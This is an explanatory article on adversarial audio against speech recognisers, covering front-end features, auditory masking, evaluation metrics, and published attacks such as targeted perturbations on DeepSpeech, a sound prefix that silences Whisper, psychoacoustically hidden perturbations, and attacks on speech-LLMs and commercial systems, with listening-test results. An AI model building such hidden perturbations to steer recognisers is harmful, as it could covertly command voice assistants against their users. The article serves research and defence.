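# What adversarial audio shows about the difference between machine and human hearing

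## How people and speech recognisers turn sound into words

Adversarial audio is sound built to make a machine detect something that a person does not hear. Much of it targets recognisers, the systems that turn speech into text. In a typical case, a listener hears an ordinary recorded sentence, perhaps with a faint hiss behind it, and the recogniser outputs a different sentence. Security researchers worry about such sounds because recognisers take spoken orders on phones and in homes. Hearing scientists use them to study how recognisers differ from people. When a recogniser's output differs from what a person hears, the recogniser is either computing something that human hearing leaves out or failing to use something that the person hears, and a carefully built sound can help show which.

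In research on adversarial audio, a feature is any property of the input that a model computes and uses in its decision. Some features correspond to things people hear, such as the loud frequency bands that separate one vowel from another, but others may not correspond to anything audible.

### Through the recogniser

Speech reaches a microphone as rapid changes in air pressure. The system measures the pressure at regular intervals, often 16,000 times a second, and stores each measurement as a whole number. This sequence of numbers is the waveform. The textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* explains that each cycle of a wave needs at least two measurements. A recording made at 16,000 measurements a second therefore holds no frequencies above 8,000 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second).

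Words are hard to find in a raw waveform, so most recognisers cut it into frames, overlapping slices that are typically 25 milliseconds long and start every 10 milliseconds. A sound hardly changes in such a short time, so the system can describe each frame by its spectrum, the amount of energy at each frequency. It calculates the spectrum with the Fourier transform, which relies on the fact that any complex wave is a sum of simple sine waves. Speech sounds produce recognisable patterns in a spectrum. In the chapter's example, someone says "she just had a baby". The vowel of "had" has peaks near 930, 1,860 and 3,020 Hz, while the vowel of "she" has its first two peaks near 540 and 2,581 Hz.

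The next step borrows from human hearing. People tell low frequencies apart better than high ones, and the mel scale, on which equal steps sound equally large, captures this:

mel(f) = 1127 × ln(1 + f/700)

The step from 100 to 200 Hz covers about 133 mels, while the step from 7,000 to 7,100 Hz covers only about 15. A bank of filters, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, adds up the energy in each band, and the system takes the logarithm of each total. The logarithm copies another trait of hearing, since people notice a small change in a quiet sound more readily than the same change in a loud one. The result is 80 or 128 numbers per frame, called log-mel features. With 80 filters, one second of sound shrinks from 16,000 samples to 8,000 numbers. The conversion discards the fine detail within each band, as well as phase, which is the position of each component wave within its cycle.

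The network that reads these numbers usually has two parts. An encoder turns the frames into a shorter sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the sound in context, and a decoder writes the text, one letter or word-piece at a time. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe how this works in Whisper, a recogniser from OpenAI. Thirty seconds of audio give 3,000 frames, and the first layers halve these to 1,500 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds, before the encoder proper begins. If X stands for the sound and y₁, y₂ and so on for the pieces of text, the decoder gives a whole transcript the probability

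p(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = p(y₁ | X) × p(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

The decoder predicts each piece from both the sound and the text so far, so patterns it has learned from language sometimes override the sound. Whisper's developers, on a page that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, reported that during development the model tended to output plausible speaker names that were almost always wrong. Many transcripts in the training data included the speaker's name, which could rarely be inferred from the audio.

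Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) models, another family of recognisers, have no decoder of this kind. A CTC model outputs one letter or a blank for each frame, merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks, so "d i i n n _ n e r r" becomes "dinner". It treats the output at each frame as independent of the others, given the sound, so it does not learn which sequences of letters are likely. Its designers can add a separate language model to supply this.

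The newest systems replace the decoder with a large language model but keep the old front end. The recogniser in *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) uses the same recipe as above, with 80 log-mel values for each 25-millisecond frame and a 10-millisecond step between frames. *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) also removes the separate encoder and feeds log-mel features to a language model, with little loss of accuracy. Some systems, such as HuBERT, instead learn their own filters from the raw waveform.

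Training adjusts the network to give a high probability to the correct text of each training recording, by reducing the negative logarithm of that probability. This quantity includes no measure of human hearing, so the network can use any property of the input numbers that helps to predict the transcript, whether or not a person could detect it. Some of these properties may be what theorists call non-robust features, which predict the right answer on ordinary data but which a tiny perturbation (an added sound) can reverse.

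### Through the ear

The usual unit for the strength of a sound, the decibel (dB), is the logarithm of a ratio. For sound in air,

level in dB = 10 × log₁₀(p² / p₀²)

where p is the average (root-mean-square) pressure of the sound and p₀, 20 millionths of a pascal, is roughly the faintest pressure people can detect. Every 10 dB multiplies the energy by ten. Human hearing covers about 0 to 120 dB and 20 to 20,000 Hz, by the figures in *Oscillation Characteristics of an Artificial Cochlear Sensory Epithelium*. The top of that range carries a million million times the energy of the bottom.

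Sound enters the cochlea, a coiled tube in the inner ear with a strip of tissue, the basilar membrane, along its length. The strip is narrow and stiff where sound comes in and wide and flexible at the far end. High frequencies shake it most near the entrance and low frequencies near the far end, so the cochlea separates a mixture of frequencies by position. *Perception Space* compares this to a prism spreading white light. Receptor cells along the strip pass the pattern to the brain, which keeps the frequencies in order. *Central Auditory Processing and Hearing Loss* traces this order as far as the auditory cortex. Up to this point, the ear and the log-mel pipeline do much the same job.

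The resemblance is weaker for faint sounds. In a silent room, people hear a sound only if it reaches a certain level, which depends strongly on frequency. *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR* (Shah and Raj, 2024) uses a formula for this threshold in quiet that gives about 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz, −5 dB near 3,300 Hz (where hearing is most sensitive) and 51 dB at 15,000 Hz. A negative value means that people can hear sounds fainter than the reference pressure. These are averages over listeners, and the audible range shrinks with age.

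A loud sound can make a quieter one at a nearby frequency inaudible. This is called masking, and the level the quieter sound must exceed to be heard is the masking threshold. Researchers describe how the threshold varies with frequency in Barks, a unit that follows the ear's own resolution; near 1,000 Hz, one Bark is roughly 160 Hz. In the approximation that Shah and Raj adopt, the threshold falls by 27 dB for each Bark below the masking tone. It falls more gently above the tone, and this upper slope becomes gentler as the tone gets louder. If the masking tone is 80 dB at 1,000 Hz, a second tone one Bark below it, near 850 Hz, must exceed about 45 dB to be audible. One Bark above it, near 1,170 Hz, the second tone must exceed about 59 dB, whereas 3 dB would be enough in a quiet room. The usual measure of masking, as defined in the notes *Frequency selectivity, masking and the critical band*,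 is this rise in the threshold, here 56 dB.

Masking also works across time. After a loud sound, the ear needs up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover, and a fainter sound of the same frequency can go unheard during that time. A loud sound can also hide a faint one that came just before it. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) attribute this to the way the auditory system processes sound, and note that the backward effect is much weaker.

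### What reaches the machine and not the person

A log-mel front end has no masking step. Shah and Raj point out that earlier models of hearing included masking, and that recent recognisers have left it out. Nobody would hear a 50 dB tone at 1,170 Hz added to the earlier 80 dB tone at 1,000 Hz. In a bank of 80 filters, though, the added tone falls in a different filter from the louder one and raises that filter's output. The logarithm then gives faint energy more weight than its loudness warrants, because a tenfold rise in energy changes the value by the same amount in a barely active band as in a loud one, unless the designers have set a floor.

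Eisenhofer and colleagues tested whether recognisers use this inaudible material. They took a recogniser trained on readings from the *Wall Street Journal* and removed everything below the hearing and masking thresholds from its test recordings. To a person the recordings should have sounded much the same, but the recogniser's word error rate, roughly the percentage of words it got wrong, rose from 5.90% to 8.74%. A new model trained on filtered recordings had an error rate of 6.50% on filtered input. A recogniser could therefore identify most words without the inaudible parts, but the original model had come to depend on them. Some of its extra errors may have occurred because, unlike the new model, it had not been trained on recordings with gaps in their spectra. The system is a 2021 hybrid of a neural network and an older statistical method, so the figures are dated, but the front end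 they concern is still in use in 2026.

People can also hear details that a recogniser's input may leave out. A recording at 16,000 samples a second cannot hold frequencies above 8,000 Hz, which people can hear, and log-mel features drop phase whether or not a listener would notice.

All calculations of this sort have to assume a playback level, because a sound file contains numbers rather than pressures and its loudness depends on the volume control. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, assume that the strongest component of each frame plays at 96 dB, and Shah and Raj do the same. At a higher volume, a listener may hear sounds that the calculation counts as silent. "Inaudible" in a paper can therefore mean "below a computed threshold", which is a weaker claim than that listeners tried to hear the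 sound and failed.

### Measuring the attack, the recogniser and the listener

An adversarial example is an input deliberately built to make a model give a wrong output. Let x be a recording that the recogniser f transcribes correctly, and let δ be the perturbation. The altered recording x + δ is adversarial if f(x + δ) differs from f(x) while a person still hears the same words. In a targeted attack, f(x + δ) must also equal one particular text. Qin and colleagues observe that untargeted attacks often produce little more than spelling errors. A successful targeted attack is more informative because it shows that the added sound can steer the model's features, not just disrupt them.

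Many experiments assume white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model, including its parameters (the numbers set during training). This lets a researcher calculate how each small change in the waveform would shift the output. White-box results can overstate the danger to a commercial system whose parameters are secret, but they are better for finding out which features a model uses.

The signal-to-noise ratio describes the size of a perturbation:

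signal-to-noise ratio in dB = 10 × log₁₀(energy of the recording / energy of the added sound)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the recording has a hundred times the energy of the added perturbation. At 0 dB the two are equal, and below 0 dB the perturbation is stronger. Some papers compute the ratio over short segments and average the results to get the segmental signal-to-noise ratio. Neither version measures audibility, because a perturbation with the same total energy can be masked by a loud vowel or stand out in a pause. Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore treat their ratio as an approximation and support it with a listening test.

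For the recogniser's mistakes the standard measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct text

If the correct text is "it is time for lunch" and the recogniser outputs "it is time for a launch", the word error rate is 40%, because there is one insertion and one substitution over five words. Insertions can push the rate above 100%. Studies of targeted attacks often compare the output with the attacker's chosen text instead of the correct text, and then 0% means that the attack succeeded completely and the recogniser failed completely. The measure also counts every word equally, so losing "the" adds as much to the rate as losing "not".

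Speech recognisers' error rates vary widely with the recording. Jurafsky and Martin list 1.4% for clearly read audiobooks and 25.5% for dinner parties with distant microphones, both from around 2023 or 2024. In 2026 the model in *LLM can Read Spectrogram* averaged 7.12% on a public benchmark, compared with 6.97% for a version that kept a trainable encoder. An attack on clean audiobooks therefore tests a recogniser in the conditions likely to be easiest for it.

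If an experimenter asks listeners whether they hear anything odd, their answers depend on caution as well as hearing, because some people say yes at the slightest suspicion and others wait until they are sure. A forced-choice test reduces this problem by making listeners pick from a fixed set of answers. Its chance level, the average score from pure guessing, is one divided by the number of options: 50% for two and 6.25% for sixteen. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used a sixteen-way choice for pictures, but for speech they had listeners pick from a dictionary of 793 words, where chance is about 0.13%. They warn that with only sixteen options people can beat chance on badly distorted pictures. A score of 30% may reflect a few surviving clues, and interpreting it requires knowing the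 number of options.

When the task is to tell two sounds apart, researchers prefer a measure called d-prime, or d′. The reasoning is that the same sound makes a slightly different impression each time, so that the impressions from each sound form a bell curve. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation, is d′. In a test where the listener hears both sounds and must say which is the altered one,

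d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct)

where z turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The √2 comes in because the listener is comparing two impressions, each with its own variability. A score of 50% gives a d′ of 0, 76% gives about 1, and 92% gives about 2.

A score at chance does not prove that two sounds are indistinguishable, because a small test can easily miss a small difference. For example, 50 right answers in 100 trials are still compatible with a true rate of 60% correct, or a d′ of about 0.36.

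### Two ways to lose track of what people hear

A feature tracks something people hear if it changes when listeners report a relevant change in the sound and stays the same when they don't. Some changes that people hear are irrelevant to recognising words. Everyone notices when a man's voice replaces a woman's, but a recogniser should output the same words for both. Feather and colleagues therefore asked their listeners to recognise words rather than judge whether two sounds were the same, because people can notice differences that a model trained only on words can rightly discard.

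Tracking can therefore fail in two ways. Let h(x) be the words a listener hears in sound x, and f(x) the words the recogniser outputs. Excess sensitivity means that f changes when h does not, because the model responds to a difference that doesn't affect the words a person hears. Excess invariance means that h changes but f does not, so the model gives the same output for two sounds that a person hears as different words.

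The distinction came from work on images. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued that research had concentrated on oversensitive networks and overlooked the opposite fault. They built images that look entirely different to a person but to which an image classifier assigned exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 of its categories. Some experiments on sound likewise examine oversensitivity, while others examine the opposite fault.

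| Experiment | What people hear | What the model does | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a perturbation to a recording | The same words | Outputs other words | Excess sensitivity |
| Distort speech that people can still follow | The same words | Loses the words | Excess sensitivity |
| Build noise-like sounds that a recogniser transcribes | Noise | Outputs words, as it would for speech | Excess invariance |
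| Match a natural sound's activations inside the model (model metamers) | Often something unrecognisable | Responds as to the natural sound | Excess invariance |

Passing one kind of test doesn't show that a model would pass the other. A recogniser that outputs "hello" for every sound is immune to perturbations, but it is also completely invariant, treating all sounds as the same. A model that copies its input never treats two different sounds as the same. Feather and colleagues concede that such a model would pass their own test while explaining nothing about how people recognise words.

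Real models can show the same split. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined a classifier of handwritten digits. It was mathematically guaranteed that, for 87% of test images, no perturbation below a set size could change the classifier's answer. The researchers then made changes below that size that led human judges to see a different digit. The classifier kept its original answers, as guaranteed. It agreed with the judges on 60% of the images that an automatic procedure altered and 12% of those that people altered by hand. Across the models the researchers compared, the more robust ones disagreed with people more often.

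This happened because the guarantee measured changes by their size in pixel values, which is a crude guide to what a person sees. A high limit forces the model to ignore some changes that matter, while a low one allows harmless changes just beyond it to fool the model. The result shows that this can happen with digits, which are far simpler than speech, but not that it does happen in speech recognisers. Measuring changes to sound presents the same problem, though, because the energy of an added sound is an equally crude guide to what a listener hears. Masking thresholds improve on raw energy because they predict whether a sound is audible, but they don't predict whether an audible change turns one word into another. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a measure of distance that always agreed with human judgements would be as hard to construct as a model that performed the task perfectly.

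## Experiments that change a recording until the machine hears another sentence

Early attempts to change a recogniser's output could only cause spelling mistakes or replace a phrase with one that sounded much like it. A person in a noisy room makes similar mistakes, so researchers could learn little from these errors about how recognisers differ from listeners. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, however, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed that they could alter an ordinary recording so that a recogniser called DeepSpeech output a sentence unrelated to the words spoken.

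### Choosing the sentence

The method is a search. Given a recording x and a target text t, a computer looks for the perturbation δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

size(δ) + c × penalty(x + δ, t)

The penalty is zero if the recogniser outputs t and positive otherwise. The constant c sets how heavily the penalty counts against the size. Without the penalty, the best perturbation would be no sound at all, and without the size term, it could be a loud, clear reading of t. Minimising the sum gives a quiet sound that still makes the recogniser output t.

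The search relies on white-box access to the recogniser. It finds the properties of the sound that the recogniser uses by their effect on the output, whether or not they correspond to anything in human speech, so nobody has to guess them in advance. Neither term of the sum measures what a person hears. Carlini and Wagner assume that a small enough perturbation will be imperceptible.

The main test used 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of read sentences, with ten wrong sentences picked at random as targets for each. An attempt counted as a success only if DeepSpeech output the target letter for letter. All 1,000 attempts succeeded.

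They measured the size of a perturbation by comparing peaks:

level of δ in dB = 20 × log₁₀(largest value in δ / largest value in x)

The perturbation's mean level was −31 dB, which puts its peak at about 2.8% of the recording's (10^(−31/20) ≈ 0.028). The 95% interval ran from −45 to −15 dB, or about 0.6% to 18% of the recording's peak. The signal-to-noise ratio compares total energies instead of peaks. Speech has brief peaks and long quieter stretches, so a steady hiss can have a low peak and still contain a fair share of the total energy.

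Carlini and Wagner also tried harder and easier targets:

| Starting sound | Intended output | Level of the perturbation | Its peak, relative to the recording's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | A different sentence | −31 dB on average | 2.8% |
| Classical music | A sentence | −20 dB on average | 10% |
| Short clip | 50 characters for every second of sound | −18 dB on average | 13% |
| Speech | No text | Below −45 dB | Under 0.6% |

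Removing words took much less added sound than inserting new ones. Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why longer recordings were easier to change. A longer recording contains more speech sounds, so the search can suppress the unwanted ones and keep those that fit the target. Music has no speech sounds to keep, which may be why the added sound needed a peak more than three times as large as it did for speech.

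The third row of the table concerns speed. DeepSpeech divides each second of sound into 50 frames and outputs at most one character for each, so it can output at most 50 characters a second. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute produces about 15 characters a second, at about six characters a word including the space. If the sound is built for it, DeepSpeech can therefore output about 500 words a minute, over three times the rate of ordinary speech.

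Random noise could make the smallest perturbations fail even when it was too weak to change DeepSpeech's transcript of ordinary speech. Perturbations that still worked after such noise was added had peaks about three times as large. This suggests that the smallest perturbations are only just strong enough to produce the target sentence, while it takes a larger change to alter the transcript of natural speech.

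### From DeepSpeech to Whisper

DeepSpeech is an old design, dating from 2014, and it was reasonable to expect its weakness to disappear as recognisers improved. Whisper, a recogniser from 2022, was trained on about 680,000 hours of recordings and copes well with noise and unfamiliar material.

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, found that this did not protect Whisper. They could greatly increase its errors, or make it output a sentence of their choice, at signal-to-noise ratios of 35 to 45 dB, where the recording has roughly 3,000 to 30,000 times the energy of the added sound. They also attacked the language detection that multilingual versions of Whisper perform before transcribing. A perturbation that made the model choose the wrong language easily degraded the rest of the transcript.

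A second group, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), tried to make Whisper output nothing. In *Muting Whisper*, they left the speech unchanged and put a fixed 0.64-second sound in front of it, building a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models. The models then output nothing for 97.8% to 99.7% of recordings that had not been used to build the sounds. A random sound in the same position had no effect. The recordings for which the models still produced text were mostly long, averaging 43 words for one model and 75 for another, compared with about 17 for the recordings that were silenced.

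This works because Whisper's vocabulary includes a marker that ends the transcript. The marker doesn't stand for any spoken word, but the added sound makes it the most likely first output, so the decoder stops before writing any words. The experiment therefore does not show that the encoder lost the words. A listener would probably hear a short burst of static followed by ordinary speech.

Newer systems that join a speech encoder to a large language model can be attacked in the same way, though less reliably. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech. A 0.64-second sound, the length that had worked on Whisper, silenced the models on almost no recordings, but it raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate from 6.6% to 22.1%. A sound five times as long silenced Qwen2-Audio on every recording.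 It silenced Granite-Speech on 98.5% of recordings when the model took the most likely piece of text at each step, but on only 46.0% when the model used beam search, which compares several candidate transcripts.

Ma and colleagues attribute the need for longer sounds to the size of the newer models. Size cannot explain the difference between the two results for Granite-Speech, because only the method of choosing the text differed. Carlini and Wagner had seen a similar effect of decoding in DeepSpeech. They refined their method and brought the mean level down to −38 dB, but the output matched the target exactly only when the recogniser took the most likely character in each frame. With beam search, the output was often close to the target but not identical. Some of what these experiments measure therefore depends on the decoding rather than on the features the model computes from the sound.

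Later versions of Whisper remain vulnerable when researchers have white-box access. In *TransferBreaker* (2026), Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues tested Whisper-large-v3-turbo and three other recognisers in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The signal-to-noise ratio was at least 27 dB, meaning the recording had at least 500 times as much energy as the perturbation. In Polish, the attack raised Whisper-large-v3-turbo's word error rate from 13.4% to 128.0%. Error rates under attack were above 100% for all twelve combinations of recogniser and language. All four recognisers date from before 2025.

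Nafez and colleagues also counted wrong characters, which helps show whether the output of these untargeted attacks was nonsense or just badly spelt. On Polish, the recogniser wav2vec 2.0 had a word error rate of 102.0% but a character error rate of 54.7%, so many of the wrong words were partly right. Across the three languages, its character error rate was between 55% and 67%, compared with 79% to 89% for the two Whisper models. Whisper's decoder may explain the difference, because early errors in its output can cause later ones. As a CTC model, wav2vec 2.0 has no such decoder.

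### White noise of the same energy

Any added sound can cover up speech. If perturbations did only this, a recogniser would make errors like those of a person at a loud party, and we would learn little from them about the features it uses. The simplest check is to replace the perturbation with white noise (a random hiss with the same average energy at every frequency) of the same total energy.

Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, ran this control on wav2vec 2.0. They added untargeted perturbations to three seconds of each recording at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, and the word error rate rose from 2.05% to as much as 35.6%. White noise of the same length and energy left the error rate within 0.2% of the value for clean speech. Because the amount of added sound was the same in both cases, the damage must come from its pattern.

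A simplified calculation shows how the gap can be so large. Suppose that a recogniser's score for some wrong letter were just a weighted sum of the N samples in the waveform. Adding δ would change the score by

w · δ = |w| × |δ| × cos θ

where w is the list of weights, |w| and |δ| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors, and θ is the angle between them. A perturbation with exactly the shape of the weights has cos θ = 1. For white noise, cos θ is typically about 1/√N in size, and it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Three seconds of sound at 16,000 samples a second contain 48,000 samples, and the square root of that is about 219. White noise of equal energy would then move the score about 219 times less than the best perturbation, and to match it the noise would need about 48,000 times the energy.

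Real recognisers are not weighted sums, and Carlini and Wagner tested how closely DeepSpeech behaves like one. If the match were exact, one straight step in the best direction would be enough to produce a chosen sentence. One step did cause errors, but it could not produce that sentence, because the penalty fell at first and then levelled off well short of the target. The weighted-sum calculation is therefore a better guide to untargeted attacks than to targeted ones.

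The white-noise control also has a weakness. Most of the energy in speech is at low frequencies, while white noise spreads its energy evenly, so a perturbation concentrated in the bands that matter for speech could mask more of it with the same energy. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) added a stricter control by shifting the perturbation in time, which keeps its energy and mix of frequencies but breaks its alignment with the speech. On a recogniser based on HuBERT, the aligned perturbation gave a word error rate of 192.8%, compared with 13.9% for the shifted copy and 9.8% for white noise of equal energy. Even at half its amplitude, and so a quarter of its energy, the aligned perturbation gave 59.1%.

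Some effective perturbations don't have to fit the speech they accompany. Raina and colleagues' sounds worked when placed before any recording. In Xie and colleagues' test, adding the same perturbation to every recording raised the error rate to 17.4%, compared with 35.6% for tailored perturbations under the same conditions. A recogniser can evidently respond to some added sounds whatever the speech, as well as to particular combinations of speech and added sound.

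### Recognisers of 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues also tested current systems, including commercial ones whose parameters are secret. They built the perturbations on other models, so the results depend on how well the perturbations transfer to the systems tested. They also used masking to help hide the added sound. The table gives word error rates for English recordings by a single speaker. The signal-to-noise ratio was about 16 dB for the perturbations and 15 dB for the white noise, so the white noise was slightly stronger.

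| Recogniser | Clean speech | With white noise | With optimised perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 2.4% | 2.6% | 27.4% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 2.2% | 2.7% | 63.6% |
| FireRed-ASR | 2.0% | 2.9% | 33.5% |
| Fun-ASR | 1.9% | 2.5% | 43.7% |
| iFlytek | 3.6% | 3.8% | 49.6% |
| Doubao | 3.5% | 3.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe | 2.2% | 6.7% | 46.1% |

White noise barely affected most of these systems, but every system made at least five times as many errors with the perturbation as with the noise. White-box access would probably produce even higher error rates, since the same method gave a rate of 111.4% on Whisper, one of the models that Zhang and colleagues used to build the perturbations. The effect differed a good deal between systems. On Chinese recordings, Doubao's error rate rose only from 1.1% to 6.3%, while Gemini 3 Flash, a general model that handles both sound and text,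 reached 81.3%. A strong command of language evidently does not enable a model to reconstruct speech that its front end has garbled.

Training a front end to tolerate noise does not protect it from adversarial perturbations either. StableToken, a front end designed to withstand noise, converts speech into a form that a language model can use. In Zhang and colleagues' test of spoken commands, it scored 96.7 on clean speech, 95.4 with white noise and 35.0 with the adversarial perturbation. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) also concludes, from earlier work on Whisper, that robustness in natural conditions does not guarantee robustness to adversarial examples.

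None of the attacks in the table tried to make a recogniser output a particular sentence. They show that recognisers of 2025 and 2026 lose words because of sounds that, at equal energy, ought to be harmless. The evidence here for the stronger finding, that a small added sound can make a recogniser output a chosen text, comes from experiments on DeepSpeech and the original Whisper.

### From a changed sentence to a feature

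All these results point to excess sensitivity in the machines, provided that listeners still hear the original words. That is a safe assumption for most of the perturbations. A sound whose peak is 3% of the recording's is very unlikely to make a person hear an unrelated sentence, and modern recognisers work well despite much stronger white noise. The assumption is less safe for the loudest of Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, whose peak was 18% of the recording's.

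Excess sensitivity doesn't depend on whether people notice the added sound. Carlini and Wagner reported no listening test and invited readers to play the examples themselves.

The features responsible are harder to identify, because the search returns a waveform in which thousands of small changes act together. Some may work through sound below the masking threshold, which a recogniser can come to depend on, as Eisenhofer and colleagues showed. Others may work through audible bands, in patterns that listeners ignore or treat as noise. Either kind of feature could produce the same wrong sentence and therefore the same word error rate.

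Zhang and colleagues measured where the effect grows inside two models by comparing each layer's response to clean and altered speech. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In HuBERT the similarity fell from 0.881 at the input to 0.079 at the last layer. In Whisper it was still 0.854 at the last layer, even though the transcripts had more errors than the original had words. A fairly small change in the encoder's output was evidently enough to make the decoder produce the wrong words. These measurements show where in the network the damage occurs, but not which property of the sound causes it.

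## Listening tests of whether people can hear the changes

Researchers need listening tests to find out whether a recogniser is responding to sound that people hear and ignore or to sound that they don't hear at all, because word error rates can't distinguish the two. Some researchers ask listeners which words they hear, and others ask whether they hear any change.

### Which words people hear

*Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) describes an attack on a model that sorts one-second recordings into ten spoken commands, such as "yes" and "stop". The attack made the model output a chosen target command in 87% of attempts. The researchers then asked 23 people to label clips from successful attacks, without telling them the original word or the target. Out of 1,500 labels, 89% were the original word, 0.6% the target and 9.4% something else. If the listeners' mistakes had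 been spread evenly over the nine wrong commands, the target would have received about 1.1% of the labels, so the changes to the audio evidently did not push people towards it.

The alterations may not have caused the other mistakes either. Alzantot and colleagues give no score for clean clips, and some of the recordings, which came from many volunteers, may have been hard to make out before they were altered. *SirenAttack* (2019) includes a test on the same collection in which each listener heard 20 clean and 20 altered clips. Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, report its scores as 93.5% for clean words and 92.0% for altered ones. In their own test, 18 listeners misidentified 13 of 216 clips, nine of them clean.

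The models showed excess sensitivity on single commands, changing their answers when people did not. These scores don't measure whether the listeners noticed a hiss or crackle behind the word.

### Hiding sound under the masking threshold

The size of a perturbation is a poor guide to whether people will hear it, because masking varies over time. While an 80 dB tone plays at 1,000 Hz, the hearing threshold at 1,170 Hz is about 59 dB, so a 50 dB perturbation there is inaudible. Once the tone has stopped and the ear has recovered, the threshold returns to about 3 dB, and a 10 dB perturbation at the same frequency is audible, although it has only a ten-thousandth of the energy. A limit on the perturbation's peak, like the one Carlini and Wagner used, allows the same faint hiss during both loud vowels and near-silence.

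In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) used a method from MP3, the format that shrinks music files by discarding what people can't hear. An MP3 encoder calculates hearing thresholds for each moment and frequency. They used these thresholds to work out how much sound they could add at each point, and placed the perturbation where the thresholds allowed it. They attacked Kaldi, a speech recogniser of the older hybrid kind that combines a neural network with a statistical model.

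The thresholds made the attack much harder. Without them, the word error rate measured against the attacker's text was 2.14%, close to complete success. When the researchers held the perturbation strictly to the thresholds, the rate was 138.21%, and doubling the search length lowered it only to 128.93%. They therefore let the perturbation exceed the thresholds somewhat, and the rate was 36.43% at the setting they used for many of their tests. These results suggest that inaudible sound alone could rarely make Kaldi output a whole chosen sentence, though a better search might have succeeded more often.

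Schönherr and colleagues also measured how far each perturbation exceeded the thresholds, averaged over all times and frequencies. For speech, the average excess was 10.11 dB with no limit, 5.49 dB at the compromise and 3.05 dB under the strict rule. It stayed above zero even under the strict rule, probably because a change at one frequency spills over into its neighbours. For music with no limit, the excess was 4.92 dB, less than half the figure for speech. Carlini and Wagner had needed larger perturbations for music than for speech, but music evidently also masks more of the added sound.

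Listeners who transcribed the altered recordings wrote down the original words as accurately as before, and none of them made out the attacker's sentence. But they could hear that something was wrong. In a second test, people rated the sound quality of several versions against the original, and Vadillo and Santana report that the altered versions scored considerably lower than the clean audio. Eisenhofer and colleagues later used a similar rating test to check whether a defence forced perturbations into the audible range.

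Qin and colleagues built masking into the search in a different way. They replaced the size of the perturbation, which Carlini and Wagner had kept small, with its excess over the masking threshold. For each short frame of sound, this is

excess(δ) = average over frequencies of max(level of δ − masking threshold, 0)

The 50 dB perturbation in the example above is 9 dB under its threshold and counts as zero, while the 10 dB one is 7 dB over and counts as 7. The search can therefore add a lot of energy under a loud vowel without penalty. It balances the excess against success in fooling the recogniser, so it limits audible sound but doesn't rule it out. The recogniser was Lingvo, a neural system current in 2019, and it output exactly the chosen sentence for all 1,000 recordings.

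### Three questions about the same clips

To test what people could hear, Qin and colleagues took 100 of these recordings and also altered each one with Carlini and Wagner's older method, using the same target sentence. They recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave each person one of three 20-question tests.

| Question | Clean audio | Masked perturbation | Older kind of perturbation |
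|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any background noise? | 19% said yes | 23% said yes | 66% said yes |
| One of these two clips is a modified version of the other. Which sounds more natural? | – | 66% picked the clean clip | 82% picked the clean clip |
| Are these two clips identical? | 85% said yes when they were | 76% said yes | 24% said yes |

The difference between 19% and 23% in the first test was not statistically significant. In the second test, guessing would have given 50%, so people could hear something in the masked clips. A rough correction for false alarms and lucky guesses puts the three tests on a common footing:

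share detected = (observed rate − rate with nothing to hear) / (1 − rate with nothing to hear)

The correction for the third test uses the share of listeners who said the clips differed, which was 24% for masked clips and 15% for identical ones. The corrected shares for the masked perturbations are about 5% in the first test, 32% in the second and 11% in the third. For the older perturbations, they are 58%, 64% and 72%. Most listeners heard the older perturbations whatever the question, but the results for the masked ones depended heavily on how the researchers asked, probably because cautious listeners answered "no noise" or "identical" when they were unsure.

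The forced choice also gives a d-prime:

d′ = √2 × z(0.66) ≈ 1.414 × 0.412 ≈ 0.58

With a d′ of about 0.58 between them, the bell curves for the clean and masked clips overlap by about 77%. Listeners preferred clean clips to those with the older perturbations 82% of the time, a d′ of about 1.29, and preferred masked clips to the older kind 83% of the time, a d′ of about 1.35. These d′ values are only approximate. If all the clips lay on a single scale of naturalness, the distances from clean to masked and from masked to older would add up to 1.93, and listeners should have preferred clean clips to the older kind about 91% of the time instead of 82%.

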